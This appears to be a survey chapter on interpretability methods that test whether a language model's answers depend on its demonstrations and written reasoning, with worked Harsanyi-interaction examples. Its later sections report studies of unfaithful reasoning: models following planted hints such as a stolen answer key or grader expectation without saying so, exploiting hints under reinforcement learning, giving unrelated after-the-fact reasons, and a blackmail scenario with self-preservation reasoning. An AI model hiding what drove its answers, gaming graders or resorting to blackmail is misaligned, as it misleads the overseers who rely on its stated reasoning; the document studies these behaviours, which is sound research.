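Swapping parts of a demonstration is often cleaner than masking them, because every prompt is still ordinary text and the lengths can be almost identical. Suppose a demonstration shows a positive review labelled "foo", and the question that follows is about another positive review. The experimenter can make the demonstration's review positive or negative and its label "foo" or "bar", then measure the log-odds of "foo" as the answer in all four versions. The four-run difference adds the values for positive–foo and negative–bar and subtracts the other two. If the model uses the pairing of review and label, the first two values might be 1 and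 the other two −1, which gives a difference of 4. If only the label matters, the values might be 1 for both "foo" versions and −1 for both "bar" versions, which gives 0.

### Random labels and swapped labels

The best-known experiment on demonstrations, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), seemed to show that pairing inputs with their correct labels hardly matters. It tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on prompts with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the label directly. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the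 kind of text and the format.

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a rule. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance and the rest follow no consistent rule, so a model that already knows how to judge sentiment can ignore the labels. Flipping every label does give the model a different rule to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models could follow the flipped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings.

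*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters could learn flipped labels on some tasks, so size is not a strict limit. Results for larger models can also be mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews with flipped labels. Its accuracy, judged by the labels' usual meanings, was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% after correct examples, so it followed the flipped rule on 52.6% of reviews. The flipped labels had a strong effect, but the model did not reliably adopt the new rule. The log-odds for each review would show whether most values were near zero or some reviews flipped completely while others did not change.

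How much the pairing matters also depends on the task. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, replaced the information that the small model Gemma-2 2B took from each example with information from wrongly paired examples. The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy on naming an athlete's sport but failed on four other tasks, including naming a country's capital. It could apparently recognize the first task from seeing athletes and sports, even when they were wrongly paired. In elementary arithmetic experiments on three older open models, consistent formatting of the examples mattered more than whether their answers were correct.

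In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed only the labels of the examples, keeping their texts, order and number fixed. The prompts also included definitions that gave every category a new label. Scored against these definitions, Mistral-7B reached 0.02 to 0.03 F1 when the examples kept the old labels and 0.49 to 0.70 when they used the new ones.

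This shows that the labels in the examples can determine the answer, but not that the model infers a rule from them. The examples were the training texts most similar to the question. Mishra and colleagues found that, on two of the three datasets, choosing the most common label among these texts recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral-7B.

### A positive joint effect from a lookup

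Invented labels prevent a model from relying on what the labels usually mean. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using labels such as "foo" and "bar" for classes of sentences. Accuracy was about 20% with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six.

They traced the jump to a signal that registers whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. With this signal, the parts of the model that look up labels find examples whose class matches the question and copy their labels, instead of attending mostly to the start of the prompt. Two examples with the same label can therefore have a large positive joint effect just because the repetition activates the lookup. An experimenter could test for this by keeping another repeated label in every run. If the joint effect disappears, it probably came from the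 repetition. Models differ in how much they depend on a repeated label. When no label repeated, Llama-3.2-3B still produced one of the labels in 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

Interactions may become negative as more examples are added, because each new example adds less if they all share a nearly fixed amount of attention. One of the lookup units placed 18% of its attention on matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

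Gao and Gao also found strong evidence that the inputs matter. In prompts with six examples, they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept the label. The log-probability of the correct label relative to the other label fell by 2.87. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08. Since the labels and their order stayed the same, a preference for the majority or most recent label cannot explain the difference.

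### How examples influence one another

Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past forms, so an example that uses one fits both the rule "form the past tense" and the rule "copy the word". When seven of ten examples were ambiguous, Gemma-2 2B still gave the right past tense 95% of the time. When Bakalova and colleagues blocked the connections between examples, so that the model processed each one separately, accuracy dropped to 56%. The unambiguous examples were the important ones, but they worked properly only if the model had processed them together with the ambiguous ones. In principle, a single unambiguous example identifies the rule, so this joint effect comes from resolving a conflict rather than combining incomplete clues.

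Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested more directly whether the contributions of examples add together. They studied the function vector, a list of numbers inside the model that represents the task. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. The vector for a whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its examples, with an average R² of at least 0.875.

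Examples can have a joint effect on the answer even when the vector is additive. In the complementary number pair, the evidence against each rival rule adds exactly, yet the two examples have a joint effect of 3.2 on the log-odds of "8". Each example's weight in the sum also depended on the other examples. In one task with ambiguous verbs, the share of attention on unambiguous examples rose from 32% to 61% when the model could process the examples together. These are simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, so the result may not extend to worked reasoning examples.

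### Values for single demonstrations

The most direct way to apply game theory to solved examples is to score each one individually. *DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adds examples to a prompt in random order and credits each with the resulting change in the model's performance on a set of test questions. Averaging an example's credit over many orders estimates its Shapley value.

These values are useful for choosing examples. When GPT-J-6B classified financial news after seeing film reviews, 16 examples with high values gave 65.2% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for random ones. But, as with passages, these values include joint effects without separating them, so they cannot be used to tell complementary examples from redundant ones. They also average out the effect of position. Xie and colleagues found that adding too many examples could lower performance even when all had positive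 values, which suggests that their effects do not simply add.

No published study appears to report pairwise or higher-order interaction scores among demonstrations, either for classification or for worked reasoning. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) accounts for interactions by searching for good combinations of examples, but this search doesn't measure how the examples depend on each other. The calculation is feasible, since *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) evaluated all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent's instructions. It found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it, which violates the rule of diminishing returns.

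The evidence on worked reasoning examples comes from measuring accuracy. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that one randomly chosen example worked about as well as several, and that a single helpful example worked better than the usual set. They infer that examples are often redundant and can interfere with one another. Unlike redundancy, interference may not produce a joint effect, because a bad example could lower the score by the same amount whatever else is in the prompt.

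### Removing an example changes the rest of the prompt

Deleting a demonstration shortens the prompt, moves the text after it, and can change which label comes last and which is most common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a test of copying and adds a control that replaces the examples with scrambled text of the same length. This comparison still cannot separate the benefit of good examples from the harm of scrambled ones. Length can matter a great deal. In *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022), even examples made of random tokens helped small models fine-tuned to label words.

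The four-run formula cancels any fixed change in log-odds that each additional example causes through length alone, but it does not cancel a benefit that comes only with the first example. If including one or both examples raises the log-odds by a total of 2 because it shows the format, the joint effect changes by 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, and the complementary number pair would score 1.2 instead of 3.2.

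A better control replaces the masked example with one of the same length and format that gives no information about the rule. The replacement should also resemble the question in style, since *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues that even a correct example can do harm if its input is expressed differently from the question. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can instead leave the text in place and block attention to it. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) did this in models that process audio, blocking attention to the examples' inputs and labels separately.

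The effect of example order should be tested separately. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, found that moving the whole block of examples within the prompt changed both accuracy and individual answers, with gains of up to 6 points when the examples came first. Shuffling the examples in Gao and Gao's prompts left the average score unchanged but changed the score by more than 1 on half of the prompts. With two demonstrations, only the run that contains both depends on their order, so a shift of 1 in that run changes the joint effect by 1. An experimenter should measure both orders and report both results and their average, because the average alone would hide a preference for the most recent label.

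## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can draw on a premise directly when it produces the answer, or it can copy the premise into its reasoning and use the copy. If masking the original premise leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the premise, or it may have already copied the premise into its reasoning.

### Keeping the steps or writing them again

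An experimenter who masks part of the prompt has to decide what to do with the reasoning that the model wrote for the full prompt. One option is to keep that text, *c*₀, in place after every masked prompt. With *y* as the fixed answer and *T* as the visible features, the value function is

*v*_fixed(*T*) = log-odds of *p*(*y* | *T*, *c*₀).

The other option is to let the model write new reasoning each time:

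*v*_new(*T*) = log-odds of Σ *p*(*c* | *T*) · *p*(*y* | *T*, *c*), summed over every possible reasoning text *c*.

Nobody can calculate that sum, so the experimenter samples some reasoning texts for each masked prompt and averages the probability of *y* after them.

The choice can determine the result. Suppose premise A is that a festival takes place in the invented town of Ostrel, and premise B is that Ostrel is in Sweden. The model writes, "The festival is in Ostrel, and Ostrel is in Sweden", and then answers "Sweden". The table gives invented log-odds of that answer.

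| Treatment of the reasoning | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten for each masked prompt | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Fixed, restates A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fixed, restates only A | −3.5 | −3.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When the model has to write its reasoning again, it can reach "Sweden" only with both premises in the prompt, and the joint effect is 5.5. When the old reasoning stays in place, it still contains whatever the experimenter masks in the prompt, so neither premise has any effect. In the last row, the written steps restate only A, so masking A changes nothing and masking B changes a lot. This result is more misleading because it looks exactly like a shortcut through B.

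Masking the written steps along with the premises solves only part of the problem. The steps then act as repeated premises, and a joint effect of A and B can appear in the runs where the steps are masked. But those runs test whether the model can combine the premises without writing anything, so a model that needs to write to combine them would still show no joint effect.

Rewriting is therefore the better way to measure whether the answer depends on the premises at all. It takes a lot of compute, since ten features and 50 samples per prompt require 51,200 reasoning texts, and the sampling adds noise that the Harsanyi formula amplifies. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines the same sampling problem for Shapley values. Storing one output per masked prompt restores their formal guarantees, but the values then reflect a single random draw. Averaging over repeated samples brings them closer to the model's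 typical behaviour.

### Direct and indirect effects

The two value functions answer different questions, and comparing them shows how much of a cue's influence passes through the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this for hints such as a statement that a professor favours a certain option. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer after prompt *x* and reasoning *c*, and let the subscript *h* mark a prompt with the hint or reasoning written in response to it. They estimated two averages:

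- **Direct effect:** *p*(*x*_h, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*), which adds the hint and keeps the old reasoning.
- **Indirect effect:** *p*(*x*, *c*_h) − *p*(*x*, *c*), which leaves the hint out and swaps in the reasoning written under it.

These do not generally add up to the hint's total effect. What is missing is a four-run difference with the hint and the new reasoning as its two features:

*p*(*x*_h, *c*_h) − *p*(*x*_h, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*_h) + *p*(*x*, *c*).

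If the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the direct effect is 0.2, the indirect effect is 0.3 and the joint effect is 0.2, for a total of 0.7. Zaman and Srivastava did not estimate the joint effect, although their runs produced all the numbers needed to calculate it.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models tested on three sets of questions. The reasoning used in the tests never mentioned the hint, so text can carry a cue's influence without naming the cue. The direct effect was usually larger when the answer appeared in metadata attached to the question, but more of the influence passed through the reasoning when black squares marked the suggested option.

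Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced this influence sentence by sentence. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had swayed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and, for each question, chose one reasoning text that led to the hinted answer. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that text, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. A test that masked the hint but kept this reasoning would therefore underestimate the hint's effect, as in the second row of the Ostrel table.

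The same choice affects which steps look important. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations changed the answers most. They then let the model continue from each point, and compared continuations that began with the original sentence to those that began with a sentence of different meaning. By this second measure, planning and backtracking mattered most. An essential calculation may still score low on this measure, because the plan before it makes the model almost certain to carry it out.

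### Changing a number in the reasoning

An informal experiment from 2023 tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed their own written arithmetic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the model had solved a problem correctly, the experimenter changed a randomly chosen number in its reasoning by at most 3, deleted everything after that number and let the model continue. A model that strictly followed its text should nearly always carry the error through to a wrong answer.

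| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning | Still correct after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4 before instruction training, two examples | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 43% | 33% |

The last column covers only problems that the model originally solved. GPT-4 might have known some of these answers without reasoning, but among problems it could solve only by writing out steps, 65% of its answers were still correct after the change.

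This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not depend on every number it wrote, but weaker evidence that it ignored its reasoning. Many numbers in a solution are copied from the problem, which the model can still read. A careful person who noticed a miscopied number would also carry on with the right one. It would be more revealing to change only the results of calculations and see whether the model needs more work to recover from an error in a harder calculation.

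The same study then used Shapley values, because changing one token at a time can miss a dependence that several tokens share. Suppose a number occurs in three places and the model outputs the majority value. Changing any one occurrence has no effect, although the model uses all three. Shapley values average each occurrence's effect over combinations of the others, so each gets a third of the credit.

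A model that needs all three numbers would have the same Shapley values as one that follows the majority rule, where any two are enough. Harsanyi interactions distinguish the two models. The majority rule has an interaction of 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, while the model that needs all three numbers has only an interaction of 1 for the triple.

In the one worked example, the more capable models spread the credit more widely across tokens. The entropy of the scores, which measures this spread, rose from 0.80 for an early model in the GPT-3 family to 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. The example is a single sentence, which is too little to establish a trend. The study also set negative values to zero and replaced the numbers with underscores in a fixed text, so later results stayed visible even when the numbers used to compute them were hidden. *SalaMAnder* (2025) also applies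 Shapley values to the components of mathematical reasoning, with one score per component.

### Tracing credit back to the prompt

Methods that score the tokens before an answer tend to credit the nearest reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, using Qwen-3 8B on questions whose evidence was scattered through a long text. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the prompt's share of the credit fell from about 19% to 7%. The share of relevant prompt tokens that scored in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%, no better than a random ranking.

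Their method, FlashTrace, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, passes the credit back in stages. It starts with the answer and scores every earlier token by how much it contributes to the model's internal representation of the answer. If *y* is the vector for the answer and *z* is one token's contribution to it, the score is

max(0, ‖*y*‖ − ‖*y* − *z*‖),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score measures how much the vector would shrink without that contribution. FlashTrace then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the credit they have just received, and scores the tokens before them in the same way.

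Suppose the first stage assigns 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second stage traces 60% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt. The prompt then receives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 64% in total. The other 36% belongs to earlier reasoning. Further stages could trace that share, but Pan, Liu and colleagues found that one extra stage was enough. The method processes all target tokens at once, which makes it over 130 times faster than the fastest competing method on a 5,000-token output.

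The evaluation of FlashTrace used MorehopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The two measures below, RISE and MAS, track how the probability of the model's original output changes when the experimenter removes or alters the highest-scoring tokens. Lower scores are better on both. IFR is the method that FlashTrace builds on, and AttnLRP is another method that uses the model's internals.

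| Method | MorehopQA, RISE | MorehopQA, MAS | MATH, RISE | MATH, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.348 | 0.446 |
| IFR | 0.146 | 0.228 | 0.354 | 0.490 |
| AttnLRP | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.368 | 0.524 |
| Masking one part at a time | 0.249 | 0.347 | 0.380 | 0.520 |

FlashTrace had the best scores on both, though its lead over IFR in RISE on MATH was tiny. A slower version that traced each reasoning token separately did slightly better on MorehopQA (0.116 and 0.193) but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

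These scores measure each token's individual contribution, not interactions between tokens. Each token gets one non-negative number, so the scores cannot show that a premise counts against the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a similar method, CAGE, in which the loss of joint effects is easy to see. CAGE scores how much each sentence influences each later one, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the influences on each sentence to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the answer.

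If all the credit for the answer goes to one written step, and the credit for that step is split equally between premises A and B, each premise gets 0.5. These scores are the same whether the model needed both premises to write the step or could have written it from either one. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative effects can be informative, but drop them because passing them along the graph makes the scores unstable.

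The evaluation of FlashTrace does point to another useful value function. Its output probability covers the original reasoning as well as the answer. On a logarithmic scale, that is

log *p*(*c*₀ | *T*) + log *p*(*y* | *T*, *c*₀).

In the Ostrel example, masking a premise would barely affect the second term, but it would lower the first term by making the written steps that restate the premise much less likely. This value function needs no new reasoning texts, so it takes far less compute than rewriting. However, it measures support for one particular wording, so a premise that affects only the style of the reasoning would still appear to matter.

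### Removing and replacing whole steps

The most direct test is to delete the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 model-dataset combinations. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed more answers, and on one task it changed over half of the answers for every model. A model may therefore not need its reasoning to reach an answer but still be misled by incorrect reasoning.

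Deleting reasoning steps can also exaggerate how much the answer depends on them, because the altered text has an unusual format. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did. The content therefore had some influence, though less than the deletion test implied.

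Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used rewriting to find out which steps are needed. They call a chain of steps sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To test whether a step is also necessary, they replace it with a different one, let a model rewrite everything after it, and repeat this *k* times. The step's score is

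1 − (average score of the *k* rewritten chains),

where a second model scores each chain for correctness and coherence. They drop steps whose score is below a threshold. On GSM8K, with Qwen-2.5-72B, this reduced the average solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it only reduced 12.5 steps to 12.3.

The results are strong evidence that many written steps on easy problems are dispensable, but weaker evidence about which steps the model used to reach its original answer. A step scores low whenever the rewritten chain reaches the answer in another way, even if the original answer depended completely on that step. The accuracy gain is also hard to interpret because the procedure uses the correct answer to select which chains to prune.

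Testing one step at a time has the same weakness as testing one number at a time. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared four ways of altering a single step, including deletion and paraphrase, and found that the outcomes were highly correlated. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. As with repeated premises, only masking several steps together would show which steps the answer depends on.

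In a rewriting test, the model may also put the removed idea back. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. In a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while plans were harder to remove and affected it more. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other contexts, changed decisions much less than using replacements sampled from the model at that point. An unnatural edit can therefore hide a real dependence, which is the opposite of what happened with filler text.

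### How reasoning models recover

Many current models write long reasoning and check it as they go. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. The researchers altered each model's own reasoning at five points and in seven ways, including adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered text eight times.

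Most models recovered from nearly every change to their written reasoning. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Even after five wrong steps in a row, with reasoning in between, the two strongest models still answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

The written reasoning was still relevant, because the models did much of the repair there. They often expressed doubt immediately after the change and then returned to the problem. A Wikipedia paragraph made the remaining reasoning 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model. The models still reached the final answer, but only after extra steps that a test of accuracy alone would not detect.

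Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Another model reworded the reasoning up to a certain point without changing its content, and this caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. In the text that followed, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from the usual 15% to about 8%, and the reasoning often became much shorter. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the rewording removed a cautious style that helps the models catch errors.

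### The answer line as a shortcut

Some tests that alter the reasoning steps mainly detect whether the text already contains the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models GSM8K's worked solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Inserting errors into the last third of a solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

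Garcia then combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect answer lines. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Both correct | Only the reasoning correct | Only the answer line correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The answer line clearly mattered more than the reasoning. For the smaller model, correct reasoning alone adds 0.38 to accuracy and a correct answer line alone adds 0.93. These gains sum to 1.31, but accuracy could rise by only 0.98, so the four-run difference has to be negative. Its value, 1.00 − 0.40 − 0.95 + 0.02 = −0.33, therefore doesn't establish that the two parts are redundant. Only log-odds could show whether they substitute for each other.

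Larger models make this error less often. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave the wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. The solutions came from a dataset, so the results do not show how these models use reasoning they have written themselves. Interaction analysis should therefore cut off the reasoning before the answer appears and include a run with the question alone.

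### Words that favour an answer without stating it

The wording of the reasoning can also push a model towards an answer. Huang, Zhang and Zhang, from Quanshi Zhang's group, tested this in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens* (2026). In one example, the model continues the prompt "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and" with "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". The researchers replaced "he learned the theory of" with an equivalent phrase, "he studied the principle of", and measured the change in the log-odds of "relativity".

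The log-odds fell by more than one unit in 82.4% of the samples for LLaMA 2-7B and in 52.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A fall of one unit divides the odds by about 2.7. Among these samples, the average fall was 2.23 for LLaMA and 3.17 for the DeepSeek model. Every reported percentage is a multiple of one seventeenth, so there were probably only 17 samples per model.

They then removed the evidence from the prompt, for example by replacing "Einstein's" with "Lily's". For LLaMA, the original words still raised the log-odds of the old answer by an average of 2.24 compared with the alternative wording. For the DeepSeek model, the original words raised the log-odds in 58.8% of the samples, by an average of 3.37, and lowered them slightly in the rest.

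These four conditions are enough to estimate a joint effect of evidence and wording. Assuming 17 samples, the original wording gave LLaMA an average gain of between 1.8 and 2.0 with the evidence in place and 2.24 without it, a difference of about −0.2 to −0.4. On average, then, the wording helped almost independently of the evidence.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may use such connotations to help produce the answer. But a simpler explanation could account for much of the result. "Theory of relativity" is a common phrase, so "theory of" makes "relativity" likely regardless of who gave the lecture. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers chose the original words from texts that had led to the answer but did not choose the alternatives that way. A fairer control would use several phrasings that the model itself wrote before reaching the same answer.

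The paper states that its examples are not strict chain-of-thought reasoning and that the experiment doesn't settle whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer. The experiment also covered only a few models. The finding is still a reason for caution when editing reasoning steps, because a paraphrase can change the log-odds considerably without changing the facts.

Scores for individual tokens did not explain the effect. Huang and colleagues calculated them with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a token as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the real text. The original words had a higher total score than the alternatives, but the scores offered "no new insights" beyond that. Huang and colleagues did not calculate interactions among the words. If "theory" and "of" favour "relativity" mainly as a phrase, their joint effect should be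 large and positive, and it should hardly change when Lily replaces Einstein.

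## Whether the stated reasoning names what the answer depended on

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits the prompt sentence that decided the answer. An experimenter can look for such omissions by comparing the premises and cues cited in the reasoning with the features in the model's large interactions.

### Cited features and used features

Suppose a prompt asks in which country a festival takes place and contains four sentences:

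- A: "The festival is held in Ostrel."
- B: "Ostrel is in Sweden."
- C: "The festival lasts three days."
- H: "Answer key: Sweden."

The model writes, "The festival is in Ostrel, and Ostrel is in Sweden, so the answer is Sweden." The table gives invented log-odds of "Sweden". The model writes new reasoning for each masked prompt. The table leaves out C because masking C changes nothing.

| | Neither A nor B | A only | B only | A and B |
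|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the answer key | −4 | −3.8 | −3.5 | −3 |
| With the answer key | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The Harsanyi interactions are 6 for H, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for A and 0.3 for A and B together. The answer key therefore accounts for 6 of the 7 units by which the four sentences raise the log-odds. Without it, the model gives "Sweden" a probability of only 5%, although both premises are still there. If the experimenter counts a feature as used when it belongs to an interaction larger than 1, the sentences fall into these groups:

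| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | none | A, B |
| Not cited | H | C |

The word "so" in the explanation also implies that A and B work together, and testing that requires measuring their interaction. If a model treated the premises as two separate hints, both could fall in the "cited and used" group without the model combining them. The experimenter should therefore sort combinations of features as well as single ones.

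### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

The explanation in the example may simply be false, but a cited premise can also appear unused because it is redundant. Suppose the log-odds are 3 if the prompt contains either the answer key (H) or both premises (A and B), and −4 otherwise. Masking either the key or the premises then changes nothing as long as the other remains visible. The full list of interactions is 7 for H, 7 for A and B together, and −7 for all three.

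In that case, the explanation describes a way the model can reach the answer. Masking cannot show whether the model used the premises or the key when both were available. Changing the key to "Norway" is more informative because the key and the premises then support different answers, but this only shows which one the model follows when they conflict.

The masking may also have distorted the output. If the replacement for H leaves "Answer key:" followed by a blank, the visible gap may make the model's output less certain. The experimenter can check this by running a prompt that omits the whole line.

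### Planted hints

Most studies add a hint, keep the cases where the answer changes to match it, and count how often the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint. This measures how often the model mentions a hint it used, but it doesn't test whether the model used the other things it cited.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test for chain-of-thought in 2023. They suggested an answer in the prompt, or arranged the solved examples so that the answer was always option A. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these biases changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks without appearing in their explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that a model may not have recognised the bias, in which case it could not have reported it. That is a good reason not to call the omission dishonest,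 but the explanation still leaves out something the answer depended on.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

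Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models available by early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered a lot:

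| Hint | Answers that changed to match it | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

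The lowest acknowledgement rate is probably an underestimate, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed to match it. If those changes happened by chance, about as many of the 650 changes in the first row did too, and excluding them would raise that row's acknowledgement rate to about 50%. The same correction would raise the last row only to about 84%.

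The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same data and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One method accepted any reasoning that matched certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and passed only the rest to a panel of models. Under this method, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the stricter judge. A model that writes "the professor says B, but I should check" has mentioned the hint without saying that it relied on it.

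The choice of method changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under phrase matching and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% in Young's experiment therefore doesn't establish an improvement on the 39% that Anthropic found, especially as Young's hints were more explicit.

### Reasoning, final answers and later explanations

Final answers mention the hint much less often than the reasoning does. In a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap is still a strong reason to specify which text a comparison uses.

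Explanations that models give afterwards can be even less complete. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought at the start of the model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had adopted his name. In a more extreme version, the stated reason was hatred of humans. The expected item appeared in over 99% of lists without an inserted thought and in 7% to 44% with one.

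The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases when that reason was plausible, and in 1% to 18% when it was extreme. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

Some of these disclosure rates may be too low. The number of follow-up questions equals the number of altered samples, so the rates apparently include lists that still contained the item. With plausible reasons, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still contained it, so the model's disclosure rate of 35% could be as high as 63% among lists that left the item out. With extreme reasons, the same correction raises its rate only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding holds.

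### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation without the hint may be incomplete rather than false, since a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer. To test this, they sampled 128 reasoning texts per question. They then estimated the chance that at least one of *k* texts mentions the hint:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where *n* is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer and *c* is the number of those that mention the hint. For a small Gemma model and a hint from a professor, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 texts.

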